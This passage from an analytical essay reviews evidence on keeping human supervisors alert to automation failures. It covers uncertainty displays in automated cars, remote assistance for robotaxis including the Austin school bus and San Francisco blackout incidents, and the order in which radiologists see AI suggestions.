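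When the drivers came up behind a slower vehicle in the right lane, their shortest time to contact averaged 1.24 seconds without the uncertain signal, 2.59 seconds with it, and 3.92 seconds when the car identified the exact lane. Drivers with the uncertain signal also looked in their mirrors more when a vehicle approached from behind. In rain that hardly affected their own view, the signal made no significant difference to where they looked.

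However, drivers without the uncertain signal felt nothing until the other vehicle was within 33 metres, so the improvement may have come from learning that a vehicle was there rather than that its position was uncertain. Comparing the moving vibration with a steady one that meant only "somewhere ahead" could have separated the two explanations. The result is still useful because object detectors routinely discard low-confidence detections. A vague signal about a discarded detection could be better for the driver than none, if there aren't too many false signals.

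### Where drivers look

When the heartbeat went from its lowest to its highest rate, drivers increased the share of time they spent looking at the road by about 22 percentage points, nearly all of it taken from the tablet. The gaze of drivers without the heartbeat didn't change significantly. But drivers with the heartbeat also spent 12% of their time looking at the display in the period before the takeover request. They reported more effort than the other group, and disliked having to keep checking for changes.

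A display at the edge of vision can reduce this demand on drivers. In another simulator study, Kunze (2019), *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, compared one with the heartbeat display. Drivers made fewer checking glances and reported less effort, while keeping the benefits for trust and driving performance. According to Krüger and colleagues, the new display added vibration at the highest level of uncertainty, so the light may not account for all of the improvement.

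A common worry about these displays is that drivers who see low uncertainty will feel free to stop watching. In Helldin's study, drivers with the bars did look away more, but Helldin and colleagues considered this a benefit because the same drivers took over faster. Drivers can safely do something else during periods of low uncertainty if the bars are accurate, but when the bars wrongly show low uncertainty, the same habit leaves drivers looking away when they need to take over.

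The heartbeat experiment had a different result. Even when the heart rate was at its lowest, drivers with the display did fewer search tasks than drivers without it, so they evidently weren't relaxing and turning to the side task. But some of their extra attention went to the display instead of the road, so they weren't necessarily better able to spot a hazard.

*An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of the simulator studies. It put 215 people through a simulated 14-minute Level 3 drive, filmed on real roads, while a see-through display over the road showed short documentaries. One group saw only the documentaries. A second group also saw wing-shaped bars beside the picture. The bars grew and turned from green through yellow to red as uncertainty rose. For a third group, the message "check environment"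 replaced the picture whenever uncertainty was high, though the sound continued. The last group had both the bars and the interruptions.

Usable gaze data from 209 people gave these average times spent looking at the film area, in rounded seconds:

| | Whole drive | Low or medium uncertainty | High uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films only | 473 | 430 | 44 |
| Bars | 512 | 465 | 46 |
| Interruptions | 376 | 352 | 25 |
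| Bars and interruptions | 355 | 332 | 23 |

People with the bars looked at the films 39 seconds longer than people without them, but the difference could easily be chance, as the margin of error runs from 48 seconds less to 126 seconds more. The last column also suggests that reassurance isn't the whole explanation. If green bars made people relax and red ones made them look up, the group with bars should have watched less of the films than the group without them when the bars were red, but the two groups watched about the same amount.

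Near the end of the drive, a pedestrian seemed about to step into the road without looking. Gerber and colleagues report that the group with bars alone was clearly late to look, even though the experts' ratings that controlled the bars were among their highest at that point. They attribute this to people treating the bars as a suggestion, and to the burden of deciding whether to stop watching an enjoyable film. The evidence for the late looking is weaker than the times in the table, because it came mainly from one researcher repeatedly watching combined gaze recordings.

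Interrupting the films worked better. Both groups who had interruptions spent significantly less time watching the films, even when the picture was back, and kept glancing at the road for a while after each interruption. People did not seem to resent the interruptions, as all four groups gave the system nearly the same usability score and remembered about the same amount from the films.

But Gerber and colleagues didn't test whether the extra glances would have led to better takeovers. Participants also had to press a button whenever they noticed a special sign the researchers had added to the roadside, and the groups didn't differ significantly in how many signs they noticed or how quickly. This is the closest any of these experiments came to measuring how well people detect something the display doesn't flag. Participants were told to look for the signs, though, so they may still have been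 worse at noticing something they didn't expect.

### Feeling informed and being informed

Takeover quality and gaze are behavioural measures. Many studies instead rely on how safe, prepared or well informed people said they felt, which can be misleading.

In *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles*, Colley, Gruler and colleagues (2021) showed 225 people online a one-minute video of an automated drive towards roadworks. They tested takeover messages, not continuous displays, but their results bear on what a display should contain. Eight of the nine groups received a takeover request eleven seconds before the video ended. The requests ranged from a bare instruction with a countdown to one with distances and highlighted road signs, with or without spoken information. The ninth group received none, as in a silent failure.

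Everyone then answered four factual questions about the scene, such as the colour of the vehicle ahead. The group with no request averaged 1.72 correct answers. The groups with the most abstract messages averaged 1.16 and 1.12, and the groups with the most specific ones averaged 1.72 and 1.84. No group differed significantly from the group with no request after correction for multiple comparisons, but there is no sign that abstract messages improved people's knowledge of the scene.

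People given specific messages did better than those given abstract ones, partly because the more detailed messages included the answer to one question, the speed limit at the roadworks. Only 37 of the 225 people correctly counted the workers on the site, and the groups didn't differ significantly on this.

People's opinions were much more favourable than their answers. On a five-point scale, those who saw only the bare visual message rated their ability to take over at 4.44, compared with 3.24 in the group with no request. They rated the system's usability at 78 out of 100, compared with 59. A message might still have improved an actual takeover, since a driver who gets none may not act at all. Colley and colleagues didn't test that because participants had no steering wheel.

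Two other studies also rely largely on participants' opinions. In *Communication of Uncertainty Information in Cooperative, Automated Driving* (2023), 34 people drove in virtual reality with confidence information presented as pictures, sound or vibration, and also without it. Sound and vibration improved trust, perceived safety and the overall experience. Participants also engaged less with their side task in critical situations when they had confidence information. This is a change in behaviour, but it doesn't show what they noticed on the road.

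Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (Lars Kunze, not Alexander Kunze of the heartbeat study) tested a preparatory alert before the takeover request in *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (2025), an online simulation with 60 people. With the alert, participants gave higher ratings for notice time, preparedness and the alert's effectiveness, and better understood the reason for the request. Their tiredness, stress and trust also had less influence on the results. The alert made switching away from a very distracting task only modestly easier.

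Measures of trust are especially hard to interpret. The face raised trust and Helldin's bars lowered it, a conflict that *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) also points out. Neither result is good or bad in itself, because how much drivers should trust a car depends on how reliable it is. A face may also raise trust simply because it looks human. The heartbeat experiment measured trust more usefully, by having drivers rate it repeatedly during the drive. With the display, trust fell as the fog thickened and the car became less reliable.

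### When the display is confidently wrong

All these benefits depend on the display showing high uncertainty when the car is likely to fail. The experimenters ensured this in several ways.

| Experiment | What determined the displayed uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Face, *Improving the Driver-Automation Interaction* | Unclear situations in the simulated drive |
| Bars, Helldin and colleagues | Simulated snow conditions |
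| Heartbeat, Kunze and colleagues | The simulator's visibility setting, with the heart rate at its maximum for 40 seconds before the failure |
| Belt, Krüger and colleagues | The true positions of other vehicles, so the vibration always covered the right lane |
| Messages, Colley and colleagues | Correct information about the roadworks |
| Sound, vibration and pictures, *Communication of Uncertainty Information in Cooperative, Automated Driving* | Critical situations in the simulated drive |
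| Wing-shaped bars, Gerber and colleagues | Average ratings by 18 experts who watched the drive |
| Preparatory alert, Tekkesinoglu and Kunze | A takeover request that was about to follow |

None of these displays used the output of perception software that could fail silently. Gerber and colleagues' method is the most realistic in that uncertainty rose and fell throughout an ordinary drive. But only four of the 18 experts rated how hard the scene would be for a machine to perceive. The others rated the stability of the road environment, or how hard it would be for a machine or a person to make decisions. Real software may report high confidence in a scene that experts find difficult, and it may fail on an empty road in low sun.

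How much safer a display would make a real car therefore depends on how many of the car's failures it would show and how drivers respond to it.

A rough calculation combines the two. In the heartbeat experiment, drivers' attention to the road rose by 22 percentage points from the lowest uncertainty to the highest. Gerber and colleagues' participants looked at the films for about five percentage points more of the drive when they had bars. Suppose that this second difference is real and comes from reassurance, and that half of drivers without any display would be watching the road when a failure occurs. Then 45% of drivers with a calm display would be watching, and 67% of drivers with a display showing high uncertainty. If the display shows high uncertainty for a share f of failures,

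share of failures with the driver watching = 0.67 × f + 0.45 × (1 − f)

A display that showed 90% of failures would raise the share that drivers catch from 50% to 65%. It would break even if it showed about 23% of failures, so even a mediocre display might help overall. But drivers would always catch fewer of the failures it doesn't show, 45% instead of the 50% they would catch with no display. And if high uncertainty often proves harmless and drivers learn to ignore it, they will catch less than the assumed 67% of the failures it does show. If that rate fell to 55%, the display would have to show half of all failures to break even.

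The numbers come from different tasks and simulators, so they only illustrate the balance. Watching the road also doesn't guarantee a response, as shown by the Volvo drivers who hit an obstacle in plain view. A display showing low uncertainty could make that problem worse by supporting a driver's belief that the car is about to brake.

Some direct evidence suggests that people follow a displayed confidence level. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer care, high displayed confidence slightly increased people's trust in the AI's advice but made their decisions worse by a small, statistically significant amount. The researchers think people probably relied too much on the advice. Low confidence made people agree with the AI less and take longer over each diagnosis. Similarly, in Luo and colleagues' virtual-reality experiment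 with 26 participants, pedestrians viewed an automated car more positively when it displayed a higher, though invented, confidence figure.

People lose trust when they can see that a system's information is wrong. In *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), participants' average confidence in a car's driving fell from 5.16 when its explanations were accurate to 3.68 when they had a low level of errors and 2.84 when they had a high level, although the car drove equally well each time. Drivers who noticed errors in an uncertainty display might also become more careful. But they would rarely find out that a display had wrongly shown high confidence, just as they would rarely find out that an alarm had failed to sound.

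The belt has a similar problem, because a driver can't tell from a still belt whether the road is clear or the sensors missed a car. Krüger and colleagues considered switching the belt off when the driver can already see the other vehicles, but pointed out that the driver might then be unable to tell whether it was off deliberately or had failed to detect anything.

An experiment on silent failures would be simple to design. Researchers could let people get used to an accurate display, present a hazard while the display showed high confidence, and compare their responses with those of people who had no display. The experiment would need to be large because each person can be surprised only once. If the display cut the share of drivers who noticed the hazard from 50% to 45%, researchers would need about 1,600 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. The heartbeat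 experiment had 34 drivers in total. An experiment that small could reliably detect only a much larger effect, so a null result from a typical simulator experiment would be only weak evidence that the display does no harm.

### Choosing a design

Of the design choices, interrupting the side task has the best evidence for getting people to look up, and moving the display to the edge of vision has the best evidence for reducing effort. Adding bars to the interruptions may help a little. Gerber and colleagues observed that people with both looked at hazards sooner than those with interruptions alone, perhaps because the bars warned them that an interruption was coming, but the difference in time spent on the films wasn't significant. Interruptions also require the car to control the screen, so they wouldn't work for a driver reading a paper book.

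The case for showing many levels of uncertainty is weaker. Drivers with the heartbeat display adjusted their trust and their work on the search task in steps as the visibility changed, which suggests that they could use several levels. But the experiment compared this display with no display, so one with two levels might have done as well in the final emergency.

Colour is a popular way to show uncertainty, but the evidence for it comes from still pictures. In the 2018 study of marks over the road, 46 people sorted images by urgency and then rated them. They sorted changes of hue, from blue through purple to red, more consistently than any of the ten other kinds of change, and gave hue the highest ratings, about 80 out of 100. Nobody was driving, participants saw the pictures side by side, and the researchers note that sunlight could make some colours hard to see on a real road.

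In the same study's pilot tests, people struggled with the concepts of system uncertainty and reliability, so the researchers asked about urgency instead. Participants also ordered four kinds of change, including saturation, in the opposite direction from that found in map research. Mapmakers may want uncertain areas to look faint because readers should rely on them less, but a driver needs to look more closely where the car's perception is uncertain. Following the map convention in a car could therefore make the marks that most need the driver's attention the hardest to notice.

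People who learn that one function is unreliable may stop trusting others that work well. Showing uncertainty separately for each function might prevent this, but Kunze's thesis found that the extra detail raises concerns about workload. A single heart rate is easier to follow, but a driver who sees it rise doesn't know whether the uncertainty comes from the lane markings or from a vehicle ahead.

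The choice between sight, sound and vibration rests mostly on participants' preferences, which conflict. Participants in the virtual-reality study responded best to sound and vibration, while Colley and colleagues' participants preferred messages without speech. The studies used different sounds, one to indicate confidence continuously and the other as an instruction to take over, so the best choice may depend on the message.

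Nobody has established how any of these displays work after months of use. Jansen and colleagues had 50 people watch real driving videos with uncertainty displays twice a day for three days, but measured their perceptions and mental load, not whether they caught hazards. The 2026 study also followed people over several sessions and assessed their experience of displays optimised with a computer's help. Owners may lose interest sooner than paid participants. The heartbeat made it harder for people to do their side task, and Gerber and colleagues think drivers might respond by turning such a display off.

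## Vehicles that stop and ask a remote person

A display of uncertainty helps only if someone in the vehicle can read it and take over. A robotaxi has no driver, so when its software needs human judgement, it sends a question to an agent at a screen, possibly thousands of miles away. This can go wrong even when the software sends the question at the right moment. An agent gave the wrong answer in the Austin school bus incident of January 2026, and three weeks earlier in San Francisco, so many cars sent questions at once that the answers came late.

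### From a question to an answer

The vehicle starts the exchange. One of Aurora's driverless lorries might ask for help with an unusual road closure, according to Interiano (2026) in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, one of the letters that robotaxi and lorry companies sent to Senator Edward Markey early that year. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, its cars ask about ambiguous scenes even when they could "confidently proceed", as an extra check.

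Waymo's system then passes the request to an available agent certified for that kind of question. Waymo's agents work from live and replayed video. Motional, another robotaxi company, gives its agents data from the outside cameras and sensors but nothing from inside the cabin.

Some of Waymo's requests to remote agents are only about whether the car is empty or clean. Others are multiple-choice questions about the scene, and an agent can also give the car a path to follow, as the Phoenix television station ABC15 describes. A Motional car that meets unusual traffic controls at a pickup area stops, describes the situation and proposes a plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around the blockage.

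In the "vast majority" of cases, a Waymo car resolves the question itself before anyone answers. If an answer arrives, the car can reject it or delay acting on it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car waits to take a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. A remote agent usually spends only seconds on a request before returning to a shared pool, and the next request may come from a different car.

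### Why companies avoid remote driving

A remote driver steers and brakes over a video link, so any delay in the link delays the braking. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can be enough to make remote driving dangerous. A car travelling at 15 metres per second, a normal city speed, covers 4.5 metres in that time. A late answer from a remote assistant does not delay braking, because the car does its own.

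Companies differ in how strictly they limit remote staff to assisting the car. May Mobility and Aurora give remote staff no access to the steering or brakes. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained agents prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. As a last resort, Tesla's staff can take direct control of a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph. Changing Lanes reports that Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide use remote driving in China.

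Tesla's reason is that a remote driver can move a badly placed car without waiting for a person to reach it. An incident in Austin in March 2026 supports this. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* describes a Waymo that stopped sideways during a U-turn near a mass shooting and blocked an ambulance. A police officer scanned a code on the car to reach Waymo's staff, then got in and drove it into a car park. The whole episode took less than three minutes, and police said the ambulance's detour had no serious consequences. A remote driver might have been faster, but would have had to steer through a crowd and emergency vehicles over a video link.

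### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear weather and daylight, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped in the right lane to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were extended. The NTSB used video to reconstruct what the traffic did next.

An empty, oncoming Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside the Waymo. The Waymo sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and another car passed on its right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", so the Waymo drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and another car followed. Six vehicles passed the bus illegally, five of them with human drivers.

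Until it got advice, the software had therefore done better than the human drivers around it, because it had detected a reason to stop and stayed put while others went past. The car would not have broken the law if it had waited for the stop arms to fold.

The NTSB's account doesn't explain why the agent answered "No". It also doesn't specify which camera views were on the screen, how sharp they were, or how long the agent looked. Passing cars may have hidden the bus for a moment. Strobing lights are dark part of the time, so a single frame could show them unlit, although the stop arms should have been visible in any clear frame. Each of these explanations would need a different remedy.

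Markey's office suggested two other explanations, but both look unlikely. One is that the agent had no US driving licence, but the agent was in Michigan, and the agents without US licences work abroad. The other is that a slow connection had delivered outdated information, but Waymo's typical one-way delay to its American centres is about 150 milliseconds, and the bus had been signalling for much longer than that. The picture could still have been frozen or badly compressed.

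The NTSB's account was still preliminary in September 2026. The safety engineer Phil Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that final reports usually take 12 to 24 months, so the board's finding on the cause may not come before 2027. The board is also examining an incident that happened two days after this one and involved a bus on a special-needs route, and it has added another from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

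In November, NHTSA opened its own inquiry into whether a software fix from late 2025 had worked. Most of the known school bus incidents happened after Waymo said every affected car had the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but schools are closed for much of the summer, and a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation.

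### What a yes-or-no question leaves out

The question in Austin combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" could mean that the agent saw some other kind of bus, or a school bus with its signals off. Asking them separately might have exposed the mistake. If the agent had said the vehicle wasn't a school bus when the car had strong evidence that it was, the car could have given less weight to the agent's answer about the signals.

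A narrow question probably also limits what the agent looks for. This is an inference, since no study described here tested remote agents with differently worded questions. The nearest evidence is the experiment in which most radiologists searching for lung nodules missed a gorilla in the scans. An agent who notices something else, such as a child running to catch the bus, may have no way to report it if the screen offers only "Yes" and "No". The NTSB hasn't said which options the agent in Austin had, or whether "can't tell" was one of them.

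A more open question, such as what the car should do next, would let the agent consider the whole scene, but it would take longer to answer, and the reply might be harder for the car to use. Motional's method is to ask for approval of a plan, but people may approve whatever a machine proposes, particularly if its plans are nearly always sensible.

How much damage a wrong answer does depends on how the car combines it with its own evidence. Suppose the car estimates a probability p that the signals are active, and agents answer wrongly with probability e, whichever answer is correct. After a "No", the car should revise its estimate to

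P(active | "No") = (p × e) ÷ (p × e + (1 − p) × (1 − e))

As an invented example, suppose the car's initial probability is 80% and agents are wrong 2% of the time. A "No" then lowers the probability to about 8%. If the car starts at 99%, a "No" lowers it only to about 67%, so the car should stay where it is. Even 8% is a high risk to take beside a bus that may be loading children, when waiting takes only a few seconds. Waymo hasn't published how its cars weigh an agent's answer.

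A second agent could check the first. If the car starts at 80%, two independent "No" answers would lower the probability to about 0.2%. But if the first agent was wrong because of a poor picture, the second will probably make the same mistake. Each second opinion also takes an agent away from another car.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But sometimes a car asked a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo (2026) later explained in a filing to California's utilities commission that these cars wait for an answer.

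For the first few hours this caused no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above their usual level and agents took longer to respond. Some cars stood at dark intersections in already heavy traffic. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and began parking the cars or calling them back.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. Waymo says that some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

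The SFCTA, the county's transport authority, gives a harsher account. It reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but only 829 were in the area, so the figure presumably counts stops rather than cars. It also reports that someone had to retrieve at least 63 cars, which is consistent with the remaining 4% of stops in Waymo's filing. At least three Waymos obstructed emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

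Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026. Its representatives said the surge had also delayed answers on the hotline for police and firefighters, and city officials complained that one response had taken almost an hour. The company wouldn't tell the hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many vehicles it had for each remote worker.

Waymo has since reduced the number of confirmation requests its cars send, a feature it introduced during its early deployment, when the fleet was smaller. Staff can now mark part of a city as having a blackout, which gives the cars enough context to cross dark intersections "more decisively". Waymo has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

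Having cars ask less often amounts to raising an alert threshold, which risks missing more real problems. Waymo says its cars recognised dark signals correctly in the vast majority of cases, so most of the questions may have been unnecessary. To judge the change, we would need to know how often agents told a car not to go. If they did so once per 1,000 requests, dropping 7,000 requests would let through seven mistakes. Police were also directing traffic by hand at some intersections that evening, a situation that later featured in one of Waymo's recalls.

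The blackout also bears on what Level 4 means. Bryant Walker Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car is properly Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stopping place while it waits for help. Smith would arguably classify a car that just pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't as Level 3, the level at which the design relies on a person to respond. Smith didn't know what Waymo's cars do while they wait, but according to the company's filing, some of the cars that asked about dark signals waited in the intersection's traffic. In ordinary conditions, when answers take seconds, the distinction would hardly matter to anyone behind the car.

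### How a queue gets out of hand

A simple invented example shows how quickly a well-staffed service can fail. Take 1,000 vehicles and 20 agents, or 50 vehicles per agent, against Waymo's 43 in February 2026. Each answer takes 30 seconds. If each vehicle asks one question an hour, the work is

1,000 questions × 30 seconds = 30,000 seconds, or 8.3 hours of work per hour

About eight agents are busy at any time, and the other 12 are free to absorb ordinary fluctuations.

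Now suppose a blackout makes each vehicle ask again six minutes after its last answer, and that vehicles stand still while they wait. All 20 agents work constantly and give 40 answers a minute, so each of the 1,000 vehicles gets one answer every 25 minutes. It drives for six of those minutes and stands still for the other 19, including the 30 seconds an agent takes to answer. Since 40 vehicles stop every minute and each stands still for 19 minutes, 760 are stationary at any time.

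While all the agents are busy, the general formula is

time standing still = (vehicles × time per answer ÷ agents) − driving time between questions

| Driving time between questions | Time from question to answer | Vehicles standing still |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | about 30 seconds | about 8 |
| 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 200 |
| 12 minutes | 13 minutes | 520 |
| 6 minutes | 19 minutes | 760 |

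Delays grow once the vehicles drive for less than about 25 minutes between questions, because every agent is then busy. Before that point, demand could more than double with hardly any delay. Waymo forecasts its staffing needs by city, time of day and expected mileage. That works when vehicles run into difficulties independently, but in a blackout they all meet the same difficulty within minutes.

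Solving the problem by hiring would be expensive. With 40 agents instead of 20, 520 vehicles would still be stationary in the last case, and nearly eliminating the wait would take about 77 agents. Halving the time per answer would have the same effect as doubling the staff, but it would also give agents less time to notice that a bus has its stop arms out. Making the vehicles ask half as often would also reduce the number stationary to 520, and a company can do that with a software update. Letting vehicles withdraw questions they have resolved, as Waymo's usually do, would also leave agents with fewer questions to answer.

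Real queues can be worse than this one. Smith saw in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others, and suspects that companies manage their vehicles' requests badly. If an agent answers the third car in a line first, that car still can't move, and it may have to send another request once the others have gone. A sensible system would answer the front car first, which requires treating the fleet as a whole instead of as separate vehicles.

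### What the companies told Senator Markey

Markey's investigation provides most of the public information about how remote assistance works across the industry. His office asked seven companies about the delay in their connections, the qualifications of their agents and the number of requests. The delays they reported, in milliseconds one way, were:

| Company | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
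| May Mobility | 100 to 140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US agents | 150 | not given |
| Nuro | 200 | not given |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 | not given |
| Motional | 300 from the vehicle, 80 back to it | not given |
| Zoox | not given | 333 |
| Aurora, Tesla | not given | not given |

Markey's office considers the spread a risk because a dangerous situation can develop in tenths of a second, but it concedes that nobody has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous. Waymo replied that its cars avoid collisions on their own and that their requests for help aren't meant for that purpose. In a separate case, a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica during school crossing hours. The remote agent's only known involvement came after the impact, when, according to the NTSB, the agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

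Waymo's argument is stronger for ordinary questions. The whole exchange takes seconds, and the agent spends most of that time looking and deciding, so an extra tenth of a second of network delay from the Philippines makes little difference. The delay in San Francisco came from the queue and would not have appeared in the table above. A regulator would learn more from a company's longest times from question to answer than from its network delay.

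Licensing is a more reasonable concern. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold local driving licences. The other companies require US licences, apart from a few Motional agents who can't get one because of a disability. Markey's office argues that a foreign test is no substitute for a US one because traffic rules differ. Waymo answers that it checks all its agents' driving records, certifies them for particular kinds of request, and keeps the more complex emergency work in the United States. Judging whether that is enough would require error rates for the Philippine and US agents. Waymo hasn't published either, and investigators have described only one wrong answer, which came from an agent in Michigan.

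All seven companies withheld the number of requests, for different reasons. May Mobility wrote that its rate changes quickly and that comparisons between companies could mislead. Aurora said only that the number varies. Waymo said that requests per mile have fallen, and called the raw number immaterial because its cars resolve most questions before an agent answers. It could address that objection by publishing both how many questions its cars ask and how many answers they use.

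Outsiders can't work out the rate of questions from staffing either. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week, or 24,000 an hour. If all 70 agents on duty did nothing but answer questions, and each answer took 30 seconds (a guess), they could handle 8,400 questions an hour, or one for every three miles driven. If they spent a tenth of their time answering questions, the rate would be one for every 28 miles. Both rates are consistent with what Waymo has disclosed.

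In an older account, cited in Markey's original letter to the companies, a former Waymo operator said in 2021 that he had to intervene around 30 times a day. Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements in all of 2020. The two figures may measure different things, and the software has changed a great deal since. Markey's office announced in a March 2026 press release that he would introduce a bill to set standards for agents' location, qualifications and delay, and to impose reporting requirements.

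### Failures that never reach an agent

However good the agents are, they can correct only the errors that come with a question:

share of errors corrected = share that come with a question × share of answers that are right

Suppose the cars in a fleet are about to make 100 errors and ask remote agents about 60 of them. Agents who are right 95% of the time will prevent 57. Perfect agents would prevent all 60, but the other 40 would still happen because nobody was looking at those cars.

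The errors in Waymo's first school bus recall could easily have happened without the cars asking a remote agent for help. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explains that its cars had stopped or were stopping for a bus when the software wrongly determined that they were in its way. They then drove on to clear the road while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The cause was a software release that changed how the cars predicted what others would do. Waymo's report doesn't mention any questions to agents, and a car that has concluded it must move out of the way has no obvious reason to ask an agent.

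Waymo found the first known case, from 22 September 2025, by monitoring its fleet. Over the next two months it received 12 citations for the same behaviour. Koopman points out that most of the reports came from Austin because buses there carry cameras that record passing vehicles, while those from Atlanta depended on witnesses. The people and cameras that caught these errors saw the car from the street, a view that no remote agent had been asked to take.

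Even an agent with time to spare may be unable to look for problems that a car hasn't reported. Tesla's staff can't connect to a car when they choose, and must wait for the company's software to assign them one. Tesla and May Mobility say they check their agents' work by reviewing past assistance sessions, so those reviews cover scenes in which a car had already asked for help. Motional also uses plans that its agents have reviewed as training data, so its cars should get better at the situations they used to ask about. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's requests in 2022 and only about 6% by 2026. But a car that drives past a school bus without asking adds nothing to that training data unless someone outside the car notices.

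## Ways to keep people looking for themselves

A supervisor who waits for an alert or a question can't catch an error that produces neither. Someone has to keep looking at the scene and judge it independently of the machine. Carmakers, hospitals, airports and railways have tried several ways to get people to do this. The most important test is to present people with something the machine has missed, but researchers have done this for only a few of the methods. For most of the others, they have measured only where people look or what they prefer.

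### A driver with a hidden backup

Cabrall and colleagues ran such a test of the Delft proposal, in which the person drives and the automation steps in when they look away. They put 91 university students in a desktop driving simulator for a little under three minutes each. While driving, the students had to keep repeating numbers shown on a laptop beside them. They met a fallen tree after about a minute and a stalled motorcycle after about two. The researchers had programmed the automation to drive into both without warning.

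After two exclusions, 26 students supervised a car that drove itself, half of them with a hand on the wheel. Another 12 drove with no automation, and 51 drove with one of four versions of the backup. Two versions responded to every long glance away, and two responded selectively. One version of each kind showed its status on the dashboard, and the other did not.

| | Encounters with a hazard | No attempt to respond | Collisions | Time classed as distracted |
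|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising, hands off | 26 | 12 | not given | 76% |
| Supervising, hand on wheel | 26 | 4 | not given | 74% |
| Driving with backup | 102 | 3 | 45 | 54% |
| Driving without automation | 24 | 0 (inferred) | 0 | 53% |

Supervisors failed to respond to 31% of the hazards, compared with 3% for people who were driving (the backup groups). The comparison isn't quite fair, because for the backup groups the researchers judged by eye whether a driver who crashed had been trying to avoid the hazard. In five more collisions they couldn't tell whether the driver had noticed it. Counting those as failures would raise the backup figure to 8%.

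A backup meant to preserve human detection can keep drivers from acting on what they detect. In 19 of the 45 collisions, the driver was trying to avoid the hazard but couldn't get control back from the automation. Another 18 came from malfunctions, in which the software left a distracted driver in control or kept control from an attentive one. A programming error had also doubled the time limits. Drivers who looked up had to watch the road for four seconds before the software counted them as attentive, but the motorcycle appeared only about two seconds ahead.

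Cabrall and colleagues favour the selective backup, which drivers liked better, and conclude from time spent off the road and drivers' own ratings that it was no less safe. But the selective version had 33 collisions in 50 encounters, compared with 12 in 52 for the other. The malfunctions make that comparison unreliable too. Hiding the backup made no measurable difference to distraction, but three minutes is too short for anyone to learn to rely on it.

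The clearest result is that the 12 people without automation avoided every hazard, despite being distracted more than half the time. Keeping people in control therefore improved their response to hazards that the automation had missed, at least in a crude simulator with two hazards a minute apart. The experiment doesn't show that the backup improved their response any further.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

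Radiologists can study an image before acting on it, so a hospital can choose when to show them an AI's suggestion. A suggestion shown early can be hard to disregard. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The share of correct ratings fell when the suggestion was wrong, from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

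People don't always defer to a machine that goes first. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the odds that a second radiologist would overturn a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when that opinion came from AI as when it came from a person. Final decisions were still less accurate when the AI went first.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tried the reverse order with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own. Those who judged first agreed with fewer of the AI's flags (65% against 71%), and they agreed with the AI less often both when it was right and when it was wrong. Among findings the AI hadn't flagged, they reported 8% as present, against 7% in the other group,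 a difference that could easily be chance.

Asking radiologists to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's took no extra time, with both groups spending about three minutes on each image. But those who committed first changed only about 5% of the diagnoses on which they and the AI differed. The AI was more accurate than either group, so they rejected some good advice as well as bad advice.

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reports a larger benefit. Twenty students learned to look for cancers in mammograms, one in ten of which contained one. They missed 21% of cancers when the machine's marks appeared only after they had given a first answer, and 29% when the marks were there from the start. The gain came from images in which the machine had marked the wrong place. There was no significant difference when it had marked nothing,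 which is the nearest equivalent of a silent failure. When the marks were correct, answering first raised misses from 6% to 11%.

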